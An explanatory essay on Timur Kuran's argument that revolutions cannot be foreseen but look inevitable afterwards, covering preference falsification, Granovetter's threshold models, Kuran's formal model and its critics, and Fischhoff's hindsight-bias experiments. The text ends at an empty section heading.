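# Kuran's argument that revolutions cannot be foreseen and later look inevitable

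## What Kuran claimed, and the threshold model behind it

The economist Timur Kuran has written since the late 1980s on why revolutions take people by surprise. He argues that nobody can know beforehand when a mass uprising will bring down a regime, because people who dislike the regime hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. He also argues that once the regime has fallen, its fall looks inevitable, because the uprising brings hidden conflicts into the open, giving scholars plenty of material to explain it with.

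Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that revolutions come as a surprise and later look inevitable. He defined a revolution as a fundamental change in the social order that comes about in a short time, through a massive shift in the political views people express. A coup that only swaps one set of leaders for another does not qualify. He did not yet rule out predicting when a revolution would come. He thought better surveys might soon let researchers track how close a society was to one, although announcing the result could itself set off the uprising or prompt the government to prevent it. Two years later, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, listed as one of his theory's predictions that revolutions "will inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise". In 1995 he made the claim the title of his contribution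 to a symposium on prediction in the social sciences, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*.

### France, Russia and Iran

For the French Revolution of 1789, Kuran relied on Alexis de Tocqueville, who had studied documents from before it. Louis XVI had no idea that a violent upheaval was coming. He regarded the middle class, soon to be the backbone of the revolt, as his strongest support. The aristocrats worried more about the Crown's encroachments on their rights than about middle-class frustration. Kuran added that even the famously shrewd Frederick the Great of neighbouring Prussia did not foresee the trouble, but this is weak evidence because Frederick died in 1786.

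Russia is a more mixed case, as Kuran acknowledged. Strikes and peasant risings had followed the revolution of 1905, and neither friends nor enemies of Nicholas II thought his power fully secure, but they did not know when it would collapse. Speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would not live to see the great upheaval in Russia. Three days before the dynasty fell in February, the British ambassador reported some disorders in the capital, "but nothing serious". A day later the Tsarina blamed the general strike on hooligans, who she supposed would have stayed at home if the weather had been very cold.

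Kuran gave most weight to Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability and the Shah's position as very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the agency judged that the police could handle them. The Soviet Union supported the Shah until the last few weeks of his rule. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as that December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April.

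Khomeini's doubts are striking because few people had better reason to look for weakness in the regime. But we know of them from books published after 1979, whereas the CIA's misjudgment was recorded at the time. Kuran chose these revolutions because they had surprised people, and compared his choice to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. He left aside regimes that fall at the end of long civil wars, and he did not deny that people sometimes see great changes coming. His three cases show that a revolution can surprise people who have excellent information and a great deal to lose, but they cannot show how often this happens.

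The puzzle is clearest in Tocqueville's own book. He documented how completely the revolution surprised the French court, yet he also wrote that "Chance played no part whatever in the outbreak of the revolution". He called it "the inevitable outcome of a long period of gestation" in which six generations had taken part. If it was so long in the making, why did the king, the nobles and France's neighbours not see it coming?

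The grievances in France were in plain view before the revolution. Merchants, labourers and soldiers all had complaints, and some of them sometimes took to the streets. The authorities even tolerated riots that stayed clear of certain quarters and kept violence to a minimum. But in Kuran's account, nobody could see how many people would join a revolt against the regime itself if they ever felt it was safe. Tocqueville's claim that the revolution was six generations in the making is compatible with that ignorance, though his certainty that chance played no part is harder to defend.

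### Private and public preferences

Kuran's explanation starts from a distinction between two kinds of political preference. A person's *private preference* is what they would choose in a secret ballot, and their *public preference* is the position they take where others can see it. When social pressure makes the two differ, the person is engaging in *preference falsification*.

When the Shah of Iran formed the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years before the revolution, for example, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join. Later accounts indicate that many of them resented having to. Kuran warned that such accounts need caution, because people who served a fallen regime have every reason to say afterwards that they did so only to avoid reprisals. Most evidence about what people privately thought under a dictatorship has the same problem.

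Falsification makes sense for the individual. One person's voice has almost no effect on whether the regime survives, but speaking out can do that person great harm. People also suffer when they compromise their integrity by keeping quiet, and Kuran built his formal model on this trade-off between reputation and integrity. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer or more rewarding, and for many people there will be some level of open opposition at which speaking out becomes the better choice.

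That level is the person's *threshold*, the share of others who must already be in open opposition before he or she joins. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) set out the general model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, adapting it from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation, in which people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour have left. Granovetter applied it to strikes, migration, new methods of birth control and walking out of boring lectures, but his main example was a riot. The more people riot, the smaller the chance that the police will catch any one of them. A person with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called an instigator, will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 100 percent will never join.

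A person's threshold depends on everything they expect to gain or lose by joining in a particular situation, not just on the strength of their convictions. A passionate opponent with a job to lose may therefore have the same threshold as a lukewarm one with nothing to lose. Granovetter drew on interviews with delinquent boys to illustrate this. Most of them did not think stealing cars was right, or even much want to do it. They joined in once others had because holding back meant losing face.

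### Granovetter's crowd of one hundred

A hypothetical crowd of 100 people has one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. (In a crowd of 100, numbers and percentages are the same.) The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. This is a *cascade*, in which each person or group that joins brings the next to its threshold. Kuran calls it a bandwagon.

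If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows because nobody in the square has a threshold of 1. The riot ends with one rioter, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting that a crowd of radicals had rioted in one square, and that in the other a demented troublemaker had broken a window while solid citizens looked on. Yet 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both. He warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". An observer who concludes from a calm square that the people in it are content makes the same mistake as one who concludes from a riot that they were all radicals. A crowd's average willingness to act is no better guide to what it will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrasted Granovetter's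 original crowd with a group whose members are far keener to act together but never do, because they all wait for someone else to throw the first rock.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. At the next step everyone whose threshold has been reached takes part, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops where F(r) = r, at a level of participation that brings out exactly as many people as are already taking part. Such a level is an *equilibrium*, meaning that it reproduces itself once people expect it. One population can have several equilibria. *Threshold Models* (2009), a set of teaching notes, contains an example with ten people. Nine have thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and the tenth will never join.

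| Number expected to take part | Number who then take part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 |

If everyone expects three participants, two turn up. Seeing two, only one comes the next time, and then nobody. If everyone expects five, seven turn up, then eight, then nine. Zero and nine are *stable* equilibria because small disturbances around them die out. Four is an *unstable* equilibrium, since one extra person moves the group to nine and one fewer moves it to zero. The same ten people, with the same preferences, can therefore settle into complete silence or near-unanimous protest. A government that saw nobody protesting could not tell how close the group was to a turnout of nine.

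Such jumps don't require contrived numbers. Granovetter also gave his crowd of 100 a normal distribution of thresholds with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around that average. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the equilibrium number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological explanation for the jump. A small change in the make-up of the crowd would be enough to cause it, but would look so trivial beside the result that nobody would identify it as the cause.

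Even someone who knew the exact distribution of thresholds in a city could fail to predict a riot. Suppose thresholds there run evenly from 0 to 99 percent and crowds of 100 form at random. The chance that a crowd contains no instigator is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent. The chance that it contains one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 percent is another 14 percent. So about half the time, a population capable of a riot of 100 produces one rioter or none. Two cities with identical populations could have quite different histories simply because different people happened to be in the crowd.

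Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth ran computer simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends' actions than to strangers'. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, almost any such influence upset the outcome of 100 rioters, and under most of the settings he tried, the most common result was a single rioter. In the altered crowd, where nobody had a threshold of 1, the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people. So the 100-person riot, which a reporter at the scene would have thought overwhelming, was much the more fragile of the two results.

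### What Kuran added

In Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, nobody hides their real preferences. He assumed that people have complete information, and he calculated each outcome from thresholds he had chosen himself. He conceded that outside such examples, thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act.

Predicting a cascade from people's thresholds is hard but not impossible, and Granovetter reported one attempt. David Dozier had data from 23 Korean villages on the month in which each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 of the villages to work out how women's thresholds varied with their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more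 than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost completely accurate. Granovetter urged caution because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the period began. Still, the result counts against the idea that cascades are unforeseeable simply because people's choices depend on one another. But Dozier had individual records and 18 examples of the same process to learn from, and nobody forecasting a revolution has these.

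Revolutions are also hard to forecast because people deliberately conceal the preferences behind their thresholds, and Kuran made this problem central to his argument. Granovetter had noted that women who adopt family planning may keep it to themselves, so others who would follow their example never learn of it. He called this "pluralistic ignorance", a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. Those women conceal something they have done, whereas people in Kuran's theory conceal what they want by actively displaying the opposite, for example by joining the ruling party or praising the leader. Kuran came to the subject through his own earlier work on preference falsification. He did not cite Granovetter in 1989, but in his 1991 article he credited both Granovetter and Schelling with lucid analyses of bandwagons.

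Concealment makes revolutions harder to forecast in two ways. First, people who hide their opposition from the police also hide it from one another, so each knows only his or her own private preference and perhaps those of relatives and close friends. Opposition leaders are in much the same position, which is why Khomeini could misjudge a movement he was leading. Second, concealment hides how many others must speak out before each opponent will. Even an honest secret ballot could reveal only how many people want the regime gone, not these thresholds, and Granovetter's two crowds differ only in the threshold of one person.

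Once a cascade has run, all 100 people in the first square have rioted, and nothing in their behaviour distinguishes the instigator from the person who held out until 99 others had joined. Similarly, the supporters of a successful revolution include people who had wanted change for years and people who joined because staying loyal had become dangerous, and all of them have reason to claim that they opposed the old regime early on. Anyone who judges earlier discontent by the size of the final crowd will conclude that the regime was bound to fall.

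## The 1989 model of an unexpected revolution

Granovetter chose the thresholds in his crowd of 100 to suit his examples. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran derived thresholds from what each person gains and loses by speaking out. This let him distinguish between people disliking a regime more and people having less to fear from opposing it, two changes that are easy to confuse.

### Reputation and integrity

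Every possible social order in the model is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The governing party stands for 0 and the opposition party for 1, and their leaders never change position. Everyone else has a private preference x somewhere on the line and chooses a public preference y. A weighted average of these public preferences determines how the two parties share power. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution.

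A person who declares y receives the utility

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is the value of the person's reputation. It equals f(s) for a government supporter and F(S) for an opposition supporter, where s and S are the two parties' weighted shares of support. Both f and F rise with the party's share, because members of a movement give one another company, help and a sense of importance. A position between the two parties earns no reputation, which Kuran admitted was an extreme simplification. N is the value of integrity, which is highest when people say what they think and falls as the gap between x and y widens.

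The formula leaves out whatever the person would gain from living under a different regime, since one person's declaration will hardly affect which regime prevails. The economist Gordon Tullock had already built a theory of revolution on the same reasoning, but he did not include integrity as a motive. If people cared only about reputation and faced the same rewards, they would all change sides at the same moment. In Iran, however, many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as his chances improved, while some held out at great risk even after the Shah had fallen. Kuran argues that those who most preferred the Shah held out longest because pretending otherwise would have compromised their integrity most.

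Kuran assumed that everyone does better by backing one of the parties than by standing alone in between, which leaves two options. Let Se be the share that people expect to side with the opposition. The government's expected share is then 1 − Se, and the two options are worth

V(0) = f(1 − Se) + N(1 − x) for supporting the government, and

V(1) = F(Se) + N(x) for supporting the opposition.

For any given Se, there is a private preference at which these are equal. People above it side with the opposition and people below it with the government. This cut-off is the threshold function, x(Se). Setting the two expressions equal and differentiating gives

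dx/dSe = −(f′(1 − Se) + F′(Se)) / (N′(x) + N′(1 − x)).

All four derivatives on the right are positive, so the cut-off falls as Se rises. The larger people expect the opposition to be, the less they need to dislike the regime before they speak out.

Kuran gave no formulas for f, F and N, but a simple example shows how they work. Let f(s) = 5 + 10s, F(S) = 1 + 10S and N(z) = 10z. A person then speaks out if x is above the cut-off of 1.2 − Se. If nobody expects any opposition, the regime's fiercest enemy, with x = 1, gets 15 from feigning loyalty and 11 from speaking out, and so feigns loyalty. At an expected opposition of 20 percent both options are worth 13, and above that this person speaks out. Someone with x = 0.5 speaks out only above 70 percent, and anyone with x below 0.2 never does. These levels of expected opposition are thresholds in Granovetter's sense. Without the integrity term,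 N, everyone would switch at 70 percent.

### Six societies

The number of people who speak out also depends on how private preferences are spread. Let g(x) be the weighted share of people whose private preferences lie above x. It falls as x rises, because fewer people hold the more extreme views. If people expect an opposition of Se, the actual opposition is

S = g(x(Se)).

The equilibria are the levels at which S equals Se. Together, g and x turn expected participation into actual participation, as F does in Granovetter's rule. But F combines incentives with discontent, whereas Kuran's model separates them, with incentives in x(Se) and discontent in g.

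Kuran drew six cases, here labelled A to F. In society A, 70 percent of people have private preferences above 0.25 and 20 percent have private preferences above 0.5. If everyone came to expect an opposition of 70 percent, the cut-off for speaking out would be 0.5, so only 20 percent would do so. People would then lower their expectations, and the opposition would shrink until nobody was left. Zero is the only equilibrium, so no rumour could start a revolution, even though everyone may want some change.

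| Society | How it differs | Open opposition | Tipping point | Stable alternative | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting case | 0 | None | None | 0 |
| B | A with more discontent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | B with better incentives to oppose | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | C with still better incentives | 1 | None | None | 0 |
| E | C with more discontent | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |
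| F | A with much better incentives | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

In society B, private preferences have moved towards the opposition. An economic downturn might cause this, or the arrival of television, which shows people how other countries are governed. B has stable equilibria at 0 and 0.8 and an unstable one at 0.5. The unstable equilibrium is a tipping point, because the opposition shrinks to 0 if people expect it to be smaller than 0.5 and grows to 0.8 if they expect it to be larger.

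In society C, the opposition has also become better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad. The tipping point drops to 0.2, and once the opposition passes that point, it grows to include everyone. Kuran defined a revolution in the model as a sudden shift of more than 0.5 in the weighted average of public preferences. The possible jumps of 0.8 in B and 1 in C both qualify.

Open opposition is zero in A, B, C and E. Someone counting protesters would see no difference between A, where no change in expectations could bring down the government, and E, where the government would fall if people expected slightly more than 15 percent to oppose it. These figures exclude the leaders of the opposition party, who openly oppose the government throughout. A real country like this would have a few known dissidents with no visible following.

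### Measuring revolutionary potential

Kuran proposed a measure of how much revolution is stored up in a quiet society. It starts with the distance from the status quo to the stable alternative, which is the size of the possible revolution. It then subtracts the distance from the status quo to the tipping point, which is the push needed to start one, and divides by the largest possible jump:

potential = (size of the revolution − push needed) / largest possible jump.

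For society B this gives (0.8 − 0.5)/1 = 0.3, and for society C (1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.8. Society F already has an opposition of 0.05, so the size is 0.95 and the push is 0.2. The largest possible jump from there is also 0.95, so the potential would be (0.95 − 0.2)/0.95 ≈ 0.79. Kuran reported 0.75 because he divided by 1 in every case, but the difference is too small to matter.

The score for society D is more misleading. Incentives to oppose have become so strong there that zero opposition is no longer an equilibrium, and a revolution follows without a further push. Kuran treated the completed revolution as the status quo, so D scores 0. Someone following the measure as C turned into D would see it drop from 0.8 to 0, the same score as A, where revolution is impossible.

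The formula also has a weakness that is easy to miss. The status quo cancels out of the numerator, so potential is just the distance between the tipping point and the stable alternative. A society with a tipping point of 0.1 and an alternative of 0.4 would score 0.3, the same as B. Yet it would need only a fifth of the push that B needs, and the resulting jump of 0.4 would be too small to count as a revolution. A forecaster would learn more from the tipping point alone, but would still have to judge how likely a sufficient push was.

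### What sets the stage and what starts a revolution

A jump in expectations can start a revolution only if there is a tipping point to cross. In society C, people who learn how many others are hiding their opposition may expect more than 20 percent to speak out. If so, those with private preferences close to 1 speak out first, followed by people who dislike the regime a little less, and so on through the population. The same news would have no lasting effect in society A.

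Changes in incentives can prepare a revolution or start one. Such changes lowered the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.2 between B and C, and removed the quiet equilibrium between C and D. But even a large increase in incentives to oppose the government may achieve little where few people privately want change. Society F has the same private preferences as A but much stronger incentives to oppose. Zero opposition is no longer an equilibrium there, but the opposition settles at 0.05, and the government needs to make only a tiny concession.

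*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from one another's choices, summarises the theory as a sudden change that occurs when outside conditions cross a critical threshold. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, connected it to a standard mathematical model of tipping points. If x is now the level of protest and a is a slowly changing pressure on the regime, protest follows the equation

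dx/dt = −x³ + x + a.

As a rises, protest increases only slightly until a passes about 0.385, when the lower equilibrium disappears and protest jumps to the upper one. Protest drops back only if a falls below about −0.385. Revolutions in Kuran's model are similarly hard to reverse. If a government lost power in society D and its allies then restored the incentives of society C, the old regime would not return, because universal opposition is also stable in C. Brummitt and colleagues also linked several countries, so that a jump in one shifted the tipping points of the others. A revolution could then skip a neighbour that was far from its tipping point and set off another revolution further away.

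Kuran explained the French and Iranian revolutions mainly by incentives. Louis XVI and his ministers had lost the will to repress. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals, hoping to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. He then vacillated over using force against the crowds, perhaps because his cancer treatment impaired his judgment. The Shah's reforms were popular, but they made opposition safer. Tocqueville thought that "the most perilous moment for a bad government" comes when it tries to reform.

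Russia's revolution owed more to coincidence. On 23 February 1917, people in Petrograd were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Together they formed a far larger crowd than any one group could have raised alone. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front. The recruits who had replaced them lost cohesion when they met the crowd, and the dynasty fell within four days.

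These histories fit the model but do not test it. Kuran already knew the outcomes when he decided which event had moved which curve, and he had no measurements of private preferences or incentives for any of the three countries. He also did not count the governments that loosened control and survived.

### Why discontent is not enough

In Kuran's model, growing discontent prepares a revolution but cannot start one. He quoted a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." Society E has the same incentives as society C, but 20 percent of its people have private preferences of 1, the most hostile position possible. None of them speaks out, because when nobody else is in opposition, the penalty for joining outweighs the discomfort of lying, even for them. Adding to their number therefore makes no immediate difference.

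Kuran thought that the two most popular theories of revolution wrongly assumed that discontented people will act. Marxists traced revolutions to changes in how societies produce goods, and theorists of relative deprivation traced them to the gap between what people expect and what they get. The assumption is reasonable when people decide largely independently. If each of 100 couples wants another child, there will probably be 100 more children. But 100 people who each want the government gone may all stay at home. Kuran cited a study by the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Most of that violence fell far short of revolution, so the finding is clearer evidence against a simple link between grievance and revolt than for Kuran's own model.

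Kuran's rule is also less general than he made it sound. It holds where even the regime's fiercest enemies will not speak out alone, as in societies A, B, C and E. In society F some people already speak out alone, and if enough others came to share their views, the equilibria at 0.05 and 0.25 would disappear. Opposition would then rise to 1 with no change in incentives and no shock to expectations. So discontent alone can start a revolution in one of his six cases. He allowed for this when he wrote that a lone rebel would only add to his misery "unless he derives immense satisfaction from integrity".

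### How much depends on the assumptions

The single line from 0 to 1 represents the Iranian opposition poorly. Clerics marched with Westernised intellectuals, pro-Soviet communists and wealthy industrialists. A communist who wanted neither the monarchy nor an Islamic state has no natural place on a line between the two. This does limited harm to the explanation of why the revolution was a surprise, which depends on how readily each person would join the crowd against the Shah, whatever they hoped would replace him. It matters more for explaining what happens afterwards, when the coalition's members discover how little they agree on.

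A more serious simplification is that people either support the government or oppose it outright. In *The dynamics of revolutions*, Michaeli and Spiro (2017) let people choose how far to dissent. A person with private view t who expresses view s suffers discomfort of |s − t|^α for misrepresenting it, and a punishment of K|s − R|^β for departing from the regime's position R. K shrinks as dissent spreads. If α is below 1, even a small lie is painful and a large one is not much worse. If the regime also punishes strong dissent much more heavily than mild dissent, its fiercest opponents stay silent and moderates start the revolution.

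Michaeli and Spiro pointed to Egypt in 2011, where moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the protests, while the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, who were most hostile to President Hosni Mubarak's regime, joined last. Michaeli and Spiro argued that in models with a two-way choice, the most extreme opponents always move first. That is true of Kuran's model, but only because he gave everyone the same incentives and the same concern for integrity, so people differ only in their private preferences. In Granovetter's model, which also has a two-way choice, a lukewarm opponent with nothing to lose can act before a passionate one with a job.

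They also argued that two-way models cannot explain how a popular policy, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's perestroika in the Soviet Union, could start a revolution. This is true of policies that only make people like the regime more, but not of policies that also make dissent safer, which Kuran used to explain the revolution in Iran.

But partial dissent does weaken the case for surprise. In the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, another of Michaeli and Spiro's examples, criticism began moderately and grew fiercer. Where people can start with mild criticism, a government may notice it spreading before anyone calls for the government's removal. Four of Kuran's societies are completely silent partly because his model gives people nothing milder to say.

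Kuran defended treating the parties' positions as fixed by arguing that a government can do little once a cascade has begun. In 1978 the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers. But nobody would have believed that he had suddenly converted to fundamentalist Islam, and his family, generals and ministers would have had to agree to any drastic change. This argument is convincing for the last few months of a regime, but less so for the years in which discontent builds up, when a government has time to change course. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes, a rich elite heads off revolution by redistributing wealth and giving the poor the vote. But a government has to know that it is in danger before it makes such concessions, and preference falsification may keep it from finding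 out.

Theorists have worked most on the assumption that everyone expects the same level of opposition. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, placed Kuran's theory among models in which a revolution depends on people switching from one set of expectations to another. He contrasted these with "global games", in which each person has slightly different private information about how strong the regime is. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin had shown that if this information is good enough, only one equilibrium remains, in which people join if their own information makes the regime look weak enough and stay home otherwise. In a recent example, *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), some citizens always attack the regime, the rest attack if their private signal is low enough, and the benchmark version of the game has a single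 equilibrium.

If there is only one equilibrium, a rumour can start a revolution only by changing what people believe about the regime's strength; making everyone expect a revolution is no longer enough. To predict a revolution, an outsider would still need to know how strong the regime was and what its citizens had heard. Private information does not always remove the other equilibria. Bueno de Mesquita's model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may occur and another in which it certainly will not. Grievances and the state of the regime affect the expected turnout only in the first. Two countries with the same economy and the same grievances could therefore face very different risks, and a researcher comparing them might wrongly conclude that grievances do not matter.

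In Kuran's model, an economic crisis or a persuasive leader, for instance, can change people's private preferences, but what people say in public cannot. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) describes a model in which it can. People sometimes copy a neighbour's expressed opinion, sometimes express the opinion they hold, and sometimes come to hold the opinion they have been expressing. If something similar happens under a dictatorship, years of feigned loyalty will turn some pretenders into believers. A society like C could then drift back towards A without anyone noticing, because both are completely quiet. Only evidence can show how often this happens, but the possibility means that hidden discontent is not necessarily growing during a long silence.

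### Leaders and first movers

In societies B, C and E, nobody outside the opposition leadership has a reason to move first, so the initial push must come from elsewhere. Kuran thought it often came from leaders, who can persuade people that discontent is widespread, turn them against the existing order, and make joining the opposition more rewarding or staying out more dangerous. He compared a leader to an entrepreneur who senses that a product will sell but discovers the demand only by selling it.

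Khomeini did all of this. He organised strikes and demonstrations to convince people that the Shah was finished. Soldiers carry great weight in the balance of public support, and the Shah had 700,000 of them, so Khomeini urged his followers to appeal to the soldiers' hearts even if the soldiers fired on them. He presented himself to the poor as a man who would redistribute wealth, and to Marxists as a democrat who would let them prepare their own revolution. Fear also helped him, because government employees could see that a victorious opposition would punish the Shah's supporters, and more of them went on strike as the opposition grew.

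Even so, Kuran did not think that talented leaders could produce a revolution at will. Generations of them might fail in a society like A, while a less gifted leader might succeed in one like C. This makes it hard to judge how much any leader achieved. Bueno de Mesquita found a related problem in a model where a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to show how much the public hates the government. Attacks succeed more easily where the population is sympathetic, so an unexpectedly effective campaign encourages others to join. But an active vanguard appears only where people are already disposed to take part if the signs are good. Violence and mass uprisings would therefore occur together even if the violence contributed little to the uprisings.

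Sometimes a crowd acts before its leaders do. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024), a review of fifty years of research, gives the storming of the Bastille as an example. When the news reached the National Assembly, the deputies at first saw it as a disaster. Some of them, including Robespierre, later led the revolution and justified its violence.

Courtois and colleagues credited Kuran with being the first in this line of research to recognise that people have an interest in hiding information about themselves. But they objected that he never explained how a revolution starts. In 1991 he had suggested that the first protesters overestimate their own influence or feel a duty to do their share. Courtois and colleagues replied that people who know nothing about others' preferences have no reason to expect to start a cascade, and that people willing to sacrifice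 themselves could do so on any day, without waiting for a triggering event.

The first reply assumes that early protesters reason well, but people who overestimate their influence do not. As for the second, some dissidents do speak out on ordinary days, and usually nobody follows them. A theory of revolution mainly has to explain why others follow on one occasion and not on the rest, and thresholds can explain this. The 1989 model does not explain the dissidents themselves, however, and assumes a core of opposition leaders who never waver.

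### Repression after the revolution

Kuran also used the model to explain why revolutionary governments turn on people who helped bring them to power. In society D everyone publicly supports the revolution, including people who privately prefer the old regime. The new rulers cannot tell who is sincere, and they have just seen how quickly apparent loyalty can vanish. Iran's new rulers executed or imprisoned thousands who had risked their lives demonstrating against the Shah. They also closed the universities for two years while professors redesigned their courses. They had some reason to worry, since the leftist Mojahedin almost immediately began organising strikes and demonstrations, hoping to set off another uprising.

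The explanation is less convincing for revolutionary France. Danton and Robespierre both died on the guillotine, and neither had joined the revolution late to protect himself. A struggle for power among the victors accounts for their deaths better than hidden loyalty to the king does.

Kuran noted that the formula for revolutionary potential can also measure the potential for a counter-revolution, but he did not work an example. After a revolution in society C, a return to the old regime would be a shift of 1, but expected support for the revolution would first have to fall by 0.8. The counter-revolutionary potential is therefore 0.2, compared with a revolutionary potential of 0.8 beforehand. In society B it is 0.5, compared with 0.3. If nothing else changes, the conditions that made the old regime easy to topple therefore make its successor hard to topple. In society D the counter-revolutionary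 potential is zero, and the new rulers are in danger only if they loosen their control.

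## Why a collapse looks inevitable afterwards

Kuran's model explains why people fail to see a revolution coming, but not why the same people later think it was bound to happen. To explain that, he turned to psychology, especially research on *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how likely or foreseeable it was.

### Judging the past with the answer in hand

Kuran relied on experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. The events were a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases.

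Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the description and estimated how likely each outcome had been. Four other groups read the same text plus a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had actually happened, and then made the same estimates. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. For the Gurkha war, which the British won, 100 students gave these average estimates:

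| Outcome | Estimate by students given no ending | Estimate by students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these four. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who had read no ending. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

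The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. According to the description, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Higher estimates can be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average, and the drop from 10.8 was small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. This experiment comes closest to a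 historian's work, because historians constantly judge what other people could have known.

Telling people to disregard the outcome made little difference. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. He thought that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do more.

### Remembering, inevitability and foreseeability

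*Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 review by Roese and Vohs, distinguishes three effects. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), come to see the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or think they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen").

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own predictions. In 1972 they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various results of US President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked 119 of the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had (67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after several months). For events they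 believed had not happened, only 57 percent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance.

These errors removed most of the surprises from the students' record. The students believed that a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30 percent chance had. Fischhoff and Beyth pointed out that someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance but remembers saying 50 may resolve to be readier for events that seem 50 percent likely, and will be just as shocked by the next 30 percent event.

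Intelligence analysts may have the same problem. In a discussion of this experiment, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observed that analysts rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow, or rarely allow themselves to. They may hide surprise to protect their reputations, so an analyst's calm after a revolution is poor evidence of what he or she expected, or even remembers expecting. Faulty memory also biases polls against Kuran's argument, because people asked after a revolution whether they saw it coming, as East Germans were in early 1990, report too little surprise.

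Whether an event had to happen is a different question from whether anybody could have known that it would. Roese and Vohs argued that people who feel they knew all along that something would happen will usually also feel that it had to happen, but that people can feel it had to happen without feeling they knew it would. They admitted that there was little experimental evidence on how separate the three effects are. Kuran's argument relies on the logical distinction between inevitability and foreseeability, which does not depend on such evidence.

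### How well the experiments hold up

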